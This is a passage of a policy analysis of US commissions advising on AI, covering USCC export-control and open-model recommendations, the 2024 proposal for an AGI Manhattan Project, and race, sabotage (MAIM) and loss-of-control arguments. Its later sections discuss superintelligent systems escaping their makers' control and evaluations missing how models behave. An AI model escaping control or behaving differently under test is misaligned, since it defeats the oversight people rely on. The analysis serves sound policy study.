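The commission had respectable reasons for keeping some things private. It received classified briefings on foreign intelligence threats, and no one proposed making those public. In its index of redactions for April 2020, the NSCAI argued that releasing a draft agenda would discourage frank discussion and might confuse the public, because the final version was different. William Barr, then the attorney general, had argued more generally in a speech two weeks before the first ruling that every branch of government needs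 a private process for making decisions, and McFadden quoted the speech in a footnote.

The argument is probably strongest for early debate among commissioners. A member appointed by one party may be more willing to try out a compromise or admit ignorance if nobody is recording the discussion. Company executives may also be more candid about their products' weaknesses. Staff drafts contain bad ideas that the commission will reject, and critics can present these as the commission's plans. EPIC's treatment of the China slides illustrates this risk.

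However, FACA already allows much of this. A committee can close all or part of a meeting to discuss classified material or trade secrets, and FOIA's exemptions still protect many documents. The government's position in court went much further, since it would have freed the commission from publishing even the dates of its meetings. A notice that the commission would meet on May 20 seems unlikely to have inhibited anyone.

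The commission still reached a unanimous vote in the nine months between the FACA ruling and the final report, which is some evidence that a commission can work openly. But members may have settled their disagreements in working groups beforehand, and so kept some of the privacy that supporters of closed deliberation want.

### Openness rules for other commissions

Congress has no standard approach to openness for the commissions it charters. The table compares the NSCAI with the USCC, the Solarium and the later National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

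| Commission | FOIA | FACA | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | Applied | Applied | Court rulings of 2019 and 2020 |
| USCC | Generally outside, as a legislative branch body | Applies since 2005 | Statute |
| Solarium | Exempt | Exempt | Section 1652 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA |
| Emerging Biotechnology | Generally outside | Generally outside | Placed in the legislative branch by the fiscal 2022 NDAA |

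The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission shows that a national security commission can do much of its work in public. It held a hearing on technology competition in June 2019, when the NSCAI was holding its early meetings in private, and posted the full transcript, witnesses' statements and supporting documents on its website. But the commission uses hearings to gather evidence, so they reveal less about how members bargain over the final text.

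Congress may have written later commissions' statutes to avoid the rulings. The FOIA ruling relied on the NSCAI's place in the executive branch. FOIA does not cover the legislative branch, and FACA concerns advice to the President and federal agencies. In December 2021, Congress placed the biotechnology commission, which resembles the NSCAI in name and purpose, in the legislative branch. The same act also placed a commission on the war in Afghanistan there.

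The timing is consistent with that explanation, but there are others. In the EPIC case, the government had argued that a commission appointed mostly by Congress does not belong in the executive branch, and placing a commission in the legislative branch also resolves that objection. Congress had also done this before the lawsuit, when it placed the 9/11 Commission in the legislative branch in 2002 and exempted it from FACA. The same law required the commission to hold public hearings where appropriate and to release public versions of its reports.

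## How the U.S.-China commission advises Congress on AI

The USCC has no end date, so its members don't depend on a single final report and can repeat a proposal the next year if Congress ignores it. Their AI advice now covers Chinese models and data as well as chips. Several of their proposals resemble later bills or laws, but where the record is clear, someone in Congress or the administration had usually suggested much the same thing first.

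### Members, hearings and the yearly report

Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations. Vice chair Mike Kuiken said in the interview *The China Commission's Report* that legislators approved both but wanted someone to keep watch on China and the executive branch. AI falls within the commission's mandate because the United States and China trade in chips, software, data and investment.

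In the spring of 2026, USCC's *Commission Members* page listed ten commissioners, five chosen by each party's leaders. Two of the Senate's seats were apparently vacant. Five of the ten terms end in December 2026 and the other five a year later, so congressional leaders can change much of the membership every year. Most commissioners are former officials or congressional aides. Kuiken worked in the Senate for nearly 23 years, and Reva Price worked for Speaker Nancy Pelosi for more than 17. They know what a committee can use and whom to call. None of the ten biographies describes a career in AI research.

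Kuiken also advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the NSCAI's work, and sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. The commission discloses both roles on its website, a fuller disclosure than the NSCAI made of Schmidt's investments. The Anthropic role still matters because the company sells access to its own models and stands to gain from limits on free Chinese ones.

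The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat. Between hearings it publishes staff papers, bulletins and commissioned research. In October 2026 it added a plain-English glossary of AI terms for Congress, according to USCC's *Research* page. The annual report follows in November, with numbered recommendations that Congress pass a law, direct an agency or hold hearings. Commissioners then present these to Congress. Price (2025), in *Opening Statement*, said they would brief members and committees over the following weeks and months. Some also testify, as Joshua Hodges did on biotechnology before a House Science subcommittee in September 2026, according to USCC.

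The private briefings may matter more than the report, but they leave little public record. Recommendation 8 of 2025, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex. Unlike the NSCAI, the commission did not attach draft bill text to its 2025 recommendations, so researchers are less likely to find copied wording, which is the best evidence of the NSCAI's influence.

### From investment screening to chips and robots

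Before 2024 the commission mostly treated AI as one of several technologies that China was pursuing. In 2017, for example, it proposed changes to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Its June 2019 hearing on technology competition dealt partly with AI. In 2024 it made AI its leading subject by calling for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

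None of the public recommendations of 2025 repeated that call. All 12 members voted for the report, according to USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), and it contained 28 recommendations. The most important one for AI was number 10, on export controls. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) breaks it into five instructions for Congress:

- Direct the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, to "require tracking technology for export-controlled advanced chips."
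- Shift the controls from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, in which foreign customers reach the most powerful exportable chips only through the cloud.
- Set up an intelligence unit inside BIS.
- Move all goods under a "presumption of denial" for China to a "policy of denial."
- Reward private citizens who report violations.

Under a presumption of denial, an exporter can still try to persuade officials to grant a license. A policy of denial leaves much less room for that, and less room for a President to trade licenses for something else. Commissioner Leland Miller said in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) that export controls should be more than a "throw in" in trade negotiations. He was explaining the commission's top recommendation, a single agency for export controls and sanctions, which he expected would take time to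 set up.

The rental plan would require BIS to create a license exception letting approved Chinese customers legally rent powerful American chips. A seller loses control of a chip once it ships, while a cloud company can check who its customers are, report suspicious activity and cut them off. But the plan depends on cloud companies noticing when a customer is a front for the military or is using the chips for espionage.

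Recommendation 14 concerned robots, drones and other autonomous systems, which the commission called "the physical embodiment of artificial intelligence." The commission proposed a task force under the National Security Advisor and tasks for ten departments. The Defense Department would deploy autonomous systems in logistics, reconnaissance and combat, and the Labor Department would retrain workers who lose their jobs to automation. The State Department would lead allied coordination on "autonomous weapons arms control." The list includes no details about what that would involve, though the wording sounds more open to limits than the NSCAI was.

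The commission also wanted a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with the United States gaining an advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve some problems that are impractical for ordinary machines, possibly including breaking the encryption that protects much of the internet. The commission asked for "significant funding" without naming a sum, along with new laboratories and a software institute modeled partly on the national AI research institutes.

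### The 2026 advice on models, chips and data

By the time of the next report, one of the commission's staff papers, Luong's *Two Loops*, had argued that chip controls cannot do everything the commission wants. Luong distinguished two ways China builds AI. One is to train advanced models, which takes many powerful chips. The other is to put AI to work in factories, collect data from the machines and use the data to improve the next systems. China publishes many of its models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Because these models need less computing power to deploy, Chinese manufacturers can gather industrial data without the best chips. Export controls could therefore slow the training of new models and still leave China with an advantage in manufacturing.

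This argument helps explain why data became so prominent in 2026. In August the commission published a brief on China's efforts to treat data as an economic asset. According to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters reporting, the commission warned in the brief that American AI companies had nearly run out of open internet text for training, while China was systematically collecting data from businesses and machines that web crawlers can't reach. Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation.

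The commission's annual report of November 18 contained 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as key. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes three that directly concern AI. Radio Free Asia has an interest in the commission's success, since the commission urged Congress in 2025 to restore the broadcaster's funding, but the summary is a plain account of the proposals.

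The commission wants independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models before anyone uses them for designated purposes, such as running critical infrastructure, doing national security work or handling sensitive personal data. Permission to use them would expire after a set time, and companies would have to disclose more about where their models came from. Disclosure matters because a company can modify a downloaded model and build it into a product without customers knowing its origin.

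Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on the same subject. It found that Chinese models were already widespread in the American economy and that much of their use was hard to track. Companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to customize and performed well, and no American model at that price was comparable. The committee also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave. A model could therefore pass the assessment in the commission's plan and still be unsafe. Temporary permission would help somewhat by letting evaluators reassess models with better tests.

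In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) made a broader case for open models, arguing that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many researchers look for flaws and help defenders prepare for attackers who use AI. This is a good argument against a general ban but a weaker one against the commission's proposal, which would let researchers study Chinese models while restricting their use in places such as power stations.

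The focus on China leaves a different gap, because a test that applies only to Chinese models would miss an American open model with the same flaw. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not they publish its weights. In its November 10 bulletin, the commission highlighted proposed Chinese rules that would restrict exports of frontier AI models. If China adopts them, fewer of its best models may reach American users, though copies already downloaded will remain in use.

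The commission proposed amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require companies selling advanced AI chips to China to show that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity America needs. The requirement would cover capacity for advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins a chip's parts together. The commission assumed that some sales would go ahead, probably because the administration had already begun to allow them.

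A proposed American Data Initiative would coordinate how the government manages data and treat data as an economic asset. It would also create an opt-in system for the use of personal data. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, would need a person's consent to sell it. Even with consent, they could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary. Congress had partly covered this transfer ban in 2024, when it barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries and companies they control. The consent rules would go much further, and they show that a commission with a security mandate may recommend privacy protections when China is the stated reason.

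### Tracing the advice into law

There doesn't seem to be a systematic count of how many USCC recommendations became law, though someone could make one from the recommendations the commission publishes by year. The count would have the same problems as one for the NSCAI, and the USCC's repeated proposals would add another. If Congress acts the third time the commission asks, a simple tally could show two failures and one success, even though a standing commission may get results by persisting.

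The commission's clearest claim of success is the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the fiscal 2019 NDAA to expand CFIUS's powers. In its 2025 list, the commission said the act adopted "many" of its 2017 recommendations. Senator John Cornyn introduced the bill on November 8, 2017, a week before the commission published that year's report. The 2017 report therefore can't have inspired the bill, though the commission had been recommending changes to CFIUS before 2017 and may have influenced the bill earlier.

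The commission returned to the subject in 2023 and 2025. By then it wanted officials to block Chinese investments that could help China become self-sufficient in critical technologies, unless the investor could show that they should be allowed. It also wanted reviews of Chinese companies that build new facilities in the United States instead of buying existing firms.

In November 2021 the commission recommended that Congress create a way to screen companies' moves of critical supply chains to China, including related investments. Senators John Cornyn and Bob Casey, a Republican and a Democrat, had introduced a bill on this in May, so the idea already had bipartisan support when the commission added its own. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. Congress wrote its own investment program into the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which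 became law in December 2025. The law enacts only part of the recommendation because it covers investment in certain technologies, not supply chains in general. The commission's current members include Livia Shmavonian, a former adviser to Casey.

Chip tracking now appears in proposed legislation. A June 2026 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require security mechanisms for certain exported chips and a report on whether chips with such mechanisms could qualify for looser export controls. The commission recommended tracking in November 2025, six months after Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* also overlaps with the commission's advice. It would amend the 2018 export control law to require licenses for exports of covered chips to countries of concern.

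The executive branch did the opposite of what the commission advised on chip licenses. On January 15, 2026, two months after the commission recommended a "policy of denial," the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing license applications for some advanced chips bound for China and Macau case by case. Exporters of such chips had faced a presumption of denial since 2022. The new rule covers chips at roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

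BIS did attach conditions. According to Mayer Brown (2026), an exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply and that the total computing power of the chips it sends to China and Macau is less than half of what it ships to American customers. Production for China also must not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The commission's 2026 proposal on manufacturing capacity resembles this last condition. It would extend the condition to memory and packaging and put it in a statute, so that a later administration could not drop it by changing a rule. If Congress passes it, the commission will deserve credit for strengthening a condition that BIS had already introduced.

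A July 2026 letter from Cotton to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is firmer evidence that legislators use the commission's research. Cotton argued that America should offer cheaper, more efficient models alongside its most advanced ones, and he cited *Two Loops* in a footnote. The footnote shows that the paper reached his office and was useful there, though he may have held the view already.

### Bipartisan experts or threat seekers

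Supporters point to the commission's unanimity. Price described the 2025 report as unanimous "once again" and said this reflected a commitment to a bipartisan China policy. The staff and members also follow the subject year after year, which few congressional offices have the resources to do.

Unanimity is weaker evidence when the members start from similar views. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, from a trade law firm, describes the commission's stance as generally hardline. Congress chartered the commission to examine threats to national security, not what Americans gain from cheap goods, joint research or free software. That focus is reasonable because companies already tell Congress about the benefits of trade with China, but Congress should not treat the reports as a full weighing of dangers and benefits.

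The quantum recommendation illustrates the risk. For the purposes of that recommendation, the commission "presumes" that China is racing to build a quantum computer able to break codes and is "likely concealing" its most advanced work. Governments do hide such programs, and waiting for proof could be harmful. But if officials treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment, almost nothing they learn could persuade them that the threat is smaller than they thought.

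*US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (Li, 2026) reports that a commission delegation went to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026, the first such trip since 2019. The commission asked to meet officials, academics and leaders of AI, biotechnology and robotics companies. "We are not travelling to reset the relationship. We are travelling to understand it," chair Randall Schriver said in *US party heads to China to examine national security implications* (2026). Kuiken complained that much of Washington's debate rested on assumptions about China that were several years old, and visiting the country is one way to test them.

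The delegation met Chinese officials, think tanks and businesses but failed to get many of the meetings it wanted, including some with leading technology companies. Kuiken considered the refusals informative. The visit was poorly timed. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reported that the delegation arrived as the United States was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Kuiken's role at Anthropic gave Chinese AI companies another reason to be careful, though it may have had nothing to do with the refusals.

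Analysts quoted in *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), thought the companies had behaved sensibly. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, said the Chinese side sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. David Zhang of the research firm Trivium China said that anything an executive told the commissioners could appear in the annual report as a reason for new restrictions. If they are right, the commission's record of recommending restrictions makes it harder for members to find out whether the restrictions are justified.

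Official Chinese reactions to the commission's trip to China were mixed. 观察者网's *时隔多年访问中国后，美反华机构：以后我们每年都要去中国* (2026) noted that the Foreign Ministry had dismissed the commission a year earlier as biased and without credibility. But the Chinese embassy in Washington welcomed the trip and hoped it would give the visitors a more balanced view. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society, an American organization, also supported it, arguing that firsthand experience improves policy. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), published on the state-run site China Economic Net, was hostile.

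The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants to return every year. Its first trip did not noticeably soften its language. Four months later, the commission published a report with chapters titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize" and "China's Predatory Diplomacy in Latin America." The chapter on China's AI industry is marked "Part One," so the commissioners presumably expect to take up the subject again.

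## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

In November 2024 the USCC asked Congress to fund a national program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China did. Its public report showed that China was investing heavily in AI, but not that it was racing to build AGI. A year later Congress created a Pentagon committee to study AGI.

### What the commission asked for

In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission made 32 recommendations and listed this one first among the ten it considered most important. All 12 members voted for the report.

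The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." These are two different goals. A system that matched an average accountant, chemist and novelist might meet the first standard but would fail the second, which is closer to what researchers call superintelligence. Officials running the program would need to know which one Congress was paying for. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the report as predicting that AGI would "usurp" rather than "surpass" the sharpest minds, so either the newspaper misquoted it or the commission later corrected the text.

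The recommendation, printed in full in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), called for Congress to authorize and fund multiyear executive branch contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The commission didn't name a sum. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, so a company may not want to build an expensive data center for a customer that could stop paying after twelve months.

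The Secretary of Defense would also give a "DX" rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem." The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers' under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Ordinary commercial orders have no rating. Most military orders have a DO rating, so a supplier must generally accept them and, if it can't deliver everything on time, fill them before unrated orders. DX orders go ahead of both. The Pentagon reserves DX ratings for a few urgent programs, such as the mine-resistant vehicles it rushed to Iraq in 2007.

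Suppose a manufacturer will finish one large transformer in June, and three customers need it that month. A hospital has an unrated order, an air base has a DO order and an AGI data center has a DX order. The data center gets the transformer. The manufacturer also has to pass the DX rating on to the companies that supply its parts. The act generally protects the manufacturer if the hospital sues over the delay.

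A DX rating would have helped AI less than it might seem. It gives some orders priority for scarce goods but doesn't increase the supply. DX orders also rank equally with one another, so if officials rated everything in the "AI ecosystem," they couldn't use the rating to prioritize among AI orders, and those orders would compete with the nuclear weapons programs that already have it. The rating also has no legal force abroad, and the commission noted that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design. Officials could use a DX order to make Nvidia serve the project before its other customers, but not to compel a factory in Taiwan to make more chips.

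### How large the project could be

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) used earlier national projects to estimate a budget for such a project. Annual spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product, which would be about $122 billion in 2025. Spending on the Apollo program peaked at about 0.8 percent, which would be $244 billion. The lower figure is about 37 times what the government spent on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025.

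Berg and Ho then worked out how much computing the higher figure would buy:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware.
2. A dollar of hardware initially buys 22 billion calculations per second, and this improves by 30 percent a year.
3. The project uses all the hardware for 100 days to train one model. The chips reach 40 percent of their theoretical speed, but simpler arithmetic doubles the number of calculations.
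4. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. At the Manhattan Project's level of spending it would be half that, or 6 × 10²⁸.

As a check, Berg and Ho projected that by the end of 2027 the United States would have Nvidia chips equivalent to 27 million of the company's H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model known when they wrote. A training run of that size would come about two years earlier than the existing trend implied.

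The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could secure that much power, because energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and officials could use the Defense Production Act to speed up orders.

The project would not need to spend much more than companies already planned to. Berg and Ho projected that spending on AI hardware in the United States would be about $230 billion a year even without the project. Much of the gain would come from pooling rival companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and move progress forward by about a year. The commission didn't recommend pooling. If the government had signed separate contracts with several companies, the chips would have remained divided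 and the gain would probably have been much smaller.

The estimate also leaves out some practical problems. Developers need time for test runs before they train a much larger model, and a buyer this big would push up chip prices. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Berg and Ho estimated computing power, and nobody knows whether that much would be enough to produce AGI.

### Who proposed it and why

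Commissioner Mike Kuiken told Axios in early 2025 that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues. He argued that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. Kuiken compared the plan to the Manhattan Project and Apollo because the government had contracted with industry for both. He seems to have been thinking partly about procurement, although "Manhattan Project" also suggests secrecy and a weapon.

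In June 2024, five months before the commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of its essays, "The Project," predicted that officials in Washington would be asking by about 2026 or 2027 whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project." The series was widely read, and the commissioners may have taken the idea from it. They may also have thought of it independently, since the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for anyone who thinks a technology could decide a war.

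Commissioner Jacob Helberg gave the proposal its most quoted defense. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Helberg argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. He also suggested faster data center permits as one way for government and industry to work together. Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military and stood to gain from higher government spending on AI.

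Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, defended the idea as a way to avoid complacency. When Axios asked whether a race to AGI would require more regulation, he said the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation. He was more worried that the United States would be "asleep at the switch" while China moved ahead.

### The missing evidence of a Chinese race

The commission's report doesn't support Helberg's claim. Its technology chapter has 27 pages on AI and a closing section on what the competition means for the United States, and neither mentions AGI. The recommendation uses the term without analyzing whether China is trying to build AGI.

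The chapter does show that China takes AI seriously. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and by 2024 about 50 Chinese companies were developing models. China's share of elite AI researchers rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022. Researchers also found that 119 of the nearly 2,000 contracts the Chinese military awarded over eight months in 2020 were for AI, mostly for practical uses such as autonomous vehicles, surveillance and maintenance. A country could do all of this to strengthen its economy and military without aiming for a system that outperforms people at everything.

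The commission also found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese AI developers trailed their American rivals by at least two years. The commission added that Chinese censorship might hold models back, since companies had to prepare thousands of questions that their chatbots would refuse to answer.

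The chapter drew on a February 2024 hearing that Helberg co-chaired. One witness's testimony, in CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, covered investment trends and the institutions behind China's commercial AI development. This was useful background on commercial development, which is not the same as a national race to AGI.

Critics also found basic errors. The commission referred to a model called "ChatGPT-3," which never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model." It also wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text." These mistakes don't affect the strategic argument, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the chapter, which is worrying when the main recommendation is a technical project on a wartime scale.

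Kuiken didn't say that intelligence had revealed a Chinese AGI program, though the commissioners received classified briefings and may have seen secret evidence. He argued that the country should act before such intelligence arrived. That precaution can be reasonable when being late would be disastrous. But his claim is weaker than Helberg's, and acting on it risks persuading China to start a race of its own if the American one is publicly announced.

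In January 2025, two months after the report came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. This showed that China was nearer the frontier than the commission's chapter suggested. DeepSeek had also said publicly that it wanted to build AGI, a goal several American companies were also pursuing, but that doesn't show that the Chinese government had organized a race.

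Some critics compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful. The comparison is a fair warning against acting on weak evidence, but it doesn't show that China isn't racing to build AGI. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it is.

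### The silence on safety

The recommendation does not cover how to test an AGI system, keep it under control or decide whether it is safe to use. In their chapter, however, the commissioners describe talks between American and Chinese officials on AI safety and warn that AI could speed up a military crisis by encouraging hasty decisions.

Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of AGI. He said there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront, but that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. That preference doesn't address the danger, because it matters much less which government built a system if nobody can control it.

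The commission's recommendation to Congress includes a detail as specific as the DX rating but no safety rules. A supporter could reply that the recommendation is only an outline and that the agency in charge would add safety rules later. But such rules tend to slow a project down, so people running a program "dedicated to racing" would have a reason to put them off.

### Why a race might defeat itself

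Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite the commission's proposal as a sign that the case for racing was gaining influence. They accept the assumptions behind that case but argue that these make a race too dangerous. They assume that the first country to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

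The first danger is war. A country that expects to lose its independence permanently has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centers before the project succeeds. An American project could avoid this if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to stay secret, but that would be difficult because it needs more power than New York City. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, and in a contest that close neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

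The assumptions behind a race to AGI also make loss of control more dangerous. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armies would threaten its own makers if they couldn't control it. To give one country a decisive lead, AI would have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to learn to control it.

Even a well-controlled system could damage American democracy. The company, official or agency in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier.

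They use game theory to argue that countries can avoid the race. The table shows what one country gains from each combination of choices, using their numbers:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman list the payoffs in their table in the reverse of the usual order. A reader who assumes the usual order would conclude that holding back is the best choice in every case, which contradicts their text.

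With these payoffs, the game is a trust dilemma. Each country does best when both hold back, but a country that expects the other to race should race too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country would want to race whatever the other did.

With these numbers, if the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than 1/9, so a country should hold back even if it sees only a 12 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

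That result depends on the payoffs, which Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 50 percent. If winning the race alone is worth more than mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what would happen to the winner. Kuiken seems to think an American victory would be good despite the risks, while Katzke and Futerman think the winner would probably face a war, an uncontrolled machine or the end of its own democracy.

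The paper admits that a rational government might still build superintelligence. In its example, American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If the officials consider these outcomes equally bad, they go ahead. An agreement would change their minds only if it cut the second risk below 10 percent, so it would need reliable inspections.

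Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspections depends on the doubtful expectation that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Companies train commercial models in the same kinds of data centers, on the same chips, so an inspector might not be able to tell from the outside what a model was for.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to the commission's proposal. Katzke and Futerman avoid the term AGI because a country might benefit from AGI gradually, by spreading it through the economy, and rivals could then keep up. That possibility doesn't much strengthen the case for the proposal, because gradual benefits would reduce the need for a crash program to get there first, and sudden ones would give rivals more reason to attack.

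*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such models can show that cooperation is possible, but not how real governments value each outcome.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt, the former NSCAI chair, rejected this kind of project in a paper published four months after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed it. His coauthors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid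 attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

The argument goes as follows:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, for example by finding their submarines, and then dictate terms to them.
2. If it lost control of the system instead, its rivals would also be in danger.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to go well.
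4. They have ways to do so, from spying and cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centers.
5. Each government knows this and so doesn't attempt to gain a monopoly.

"Superintelligence Strategy", which Schmidt co-wrote, opposes a bid for dominance in AI but still supports American strength in the field and competition with China. Like the NSCAI, it recommends making more chips in the United States, bringing in foreign AI scientists and adopting AI weapons.

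A rival may struggle to tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary AI industry, because both can use the same chips and data centers. Satellite photos can show a huge data center but not how capable the model inside has become. A rival that waits until it is certain may act too late, but acting earlier risks starting a war over a commercial product.

Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than MAIM because each side threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can recognize. MAIM requires a country to strike first, based on a guess about someone else's research. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize part of this problem and propose that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, make data centers more transparent, and build them far from cities. These measures would help, but governments would have to agree on them before a crisis and then believe what they told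 each other.

Sabotage might also fail. Berg and Ho assumed a single site because that would be the hardest to power, but a project's managers could spread training across several places and keep copies of a model elsewhere. An attack might then delay the project by only a few months and give the victim a reason to hide the next project better.

China would also have to convince American leaders that it would carry out its threat to attack an American data center despite the danger of nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack is plausible, because a cyberattack or conventional strike might not provoke full retaliation. That makes an attack more likely but doesn't make the standoff more stable, because American leaders might continue with the project if they thought they could survive a limited attack.

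Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, and that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were under way. Those companies have since built much stronger models. Deterrence has not visibly slowed them, perhaps because rivals do not yet see them as making a bid for dominance, or because the threat of sabotage is too weak.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers readers to other assessments of the idea, including one by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. The paper also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. An American project would depend on Taiwanese chips, so it could make its own supply less secure.

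A rival could respond more quietly to an American project by stealing its results. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which cites the commission's proposal, claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI labs. If so, China could get much of what a crash program produced. Katzke and Futerman note that even the original Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Supporters of a national project see this risk as a reason for more government security, but Katzke and Futerman argue that better security would give a rival that can't copy the work more reason to destroy it.

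MAIM is more convincing as a warning than as a plan for keeping the peace. Foreign governments may be unsure what a private company intends, but they would have much less doubt about the purpose of a government program that Congress had publicly "dedicated to racing."

### What followed

Axios reported that in early 2025 the commissioners were taking their report to legislators and administration officials while Congress was mostly occupied with a budget bill. The commission left the proposal out of its public recommendations that November, but Luong still used the 2024 definition of AGI in a commission paper published in March 2026.

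The table compares the commission's proposal with two later government efforts that resemble it.

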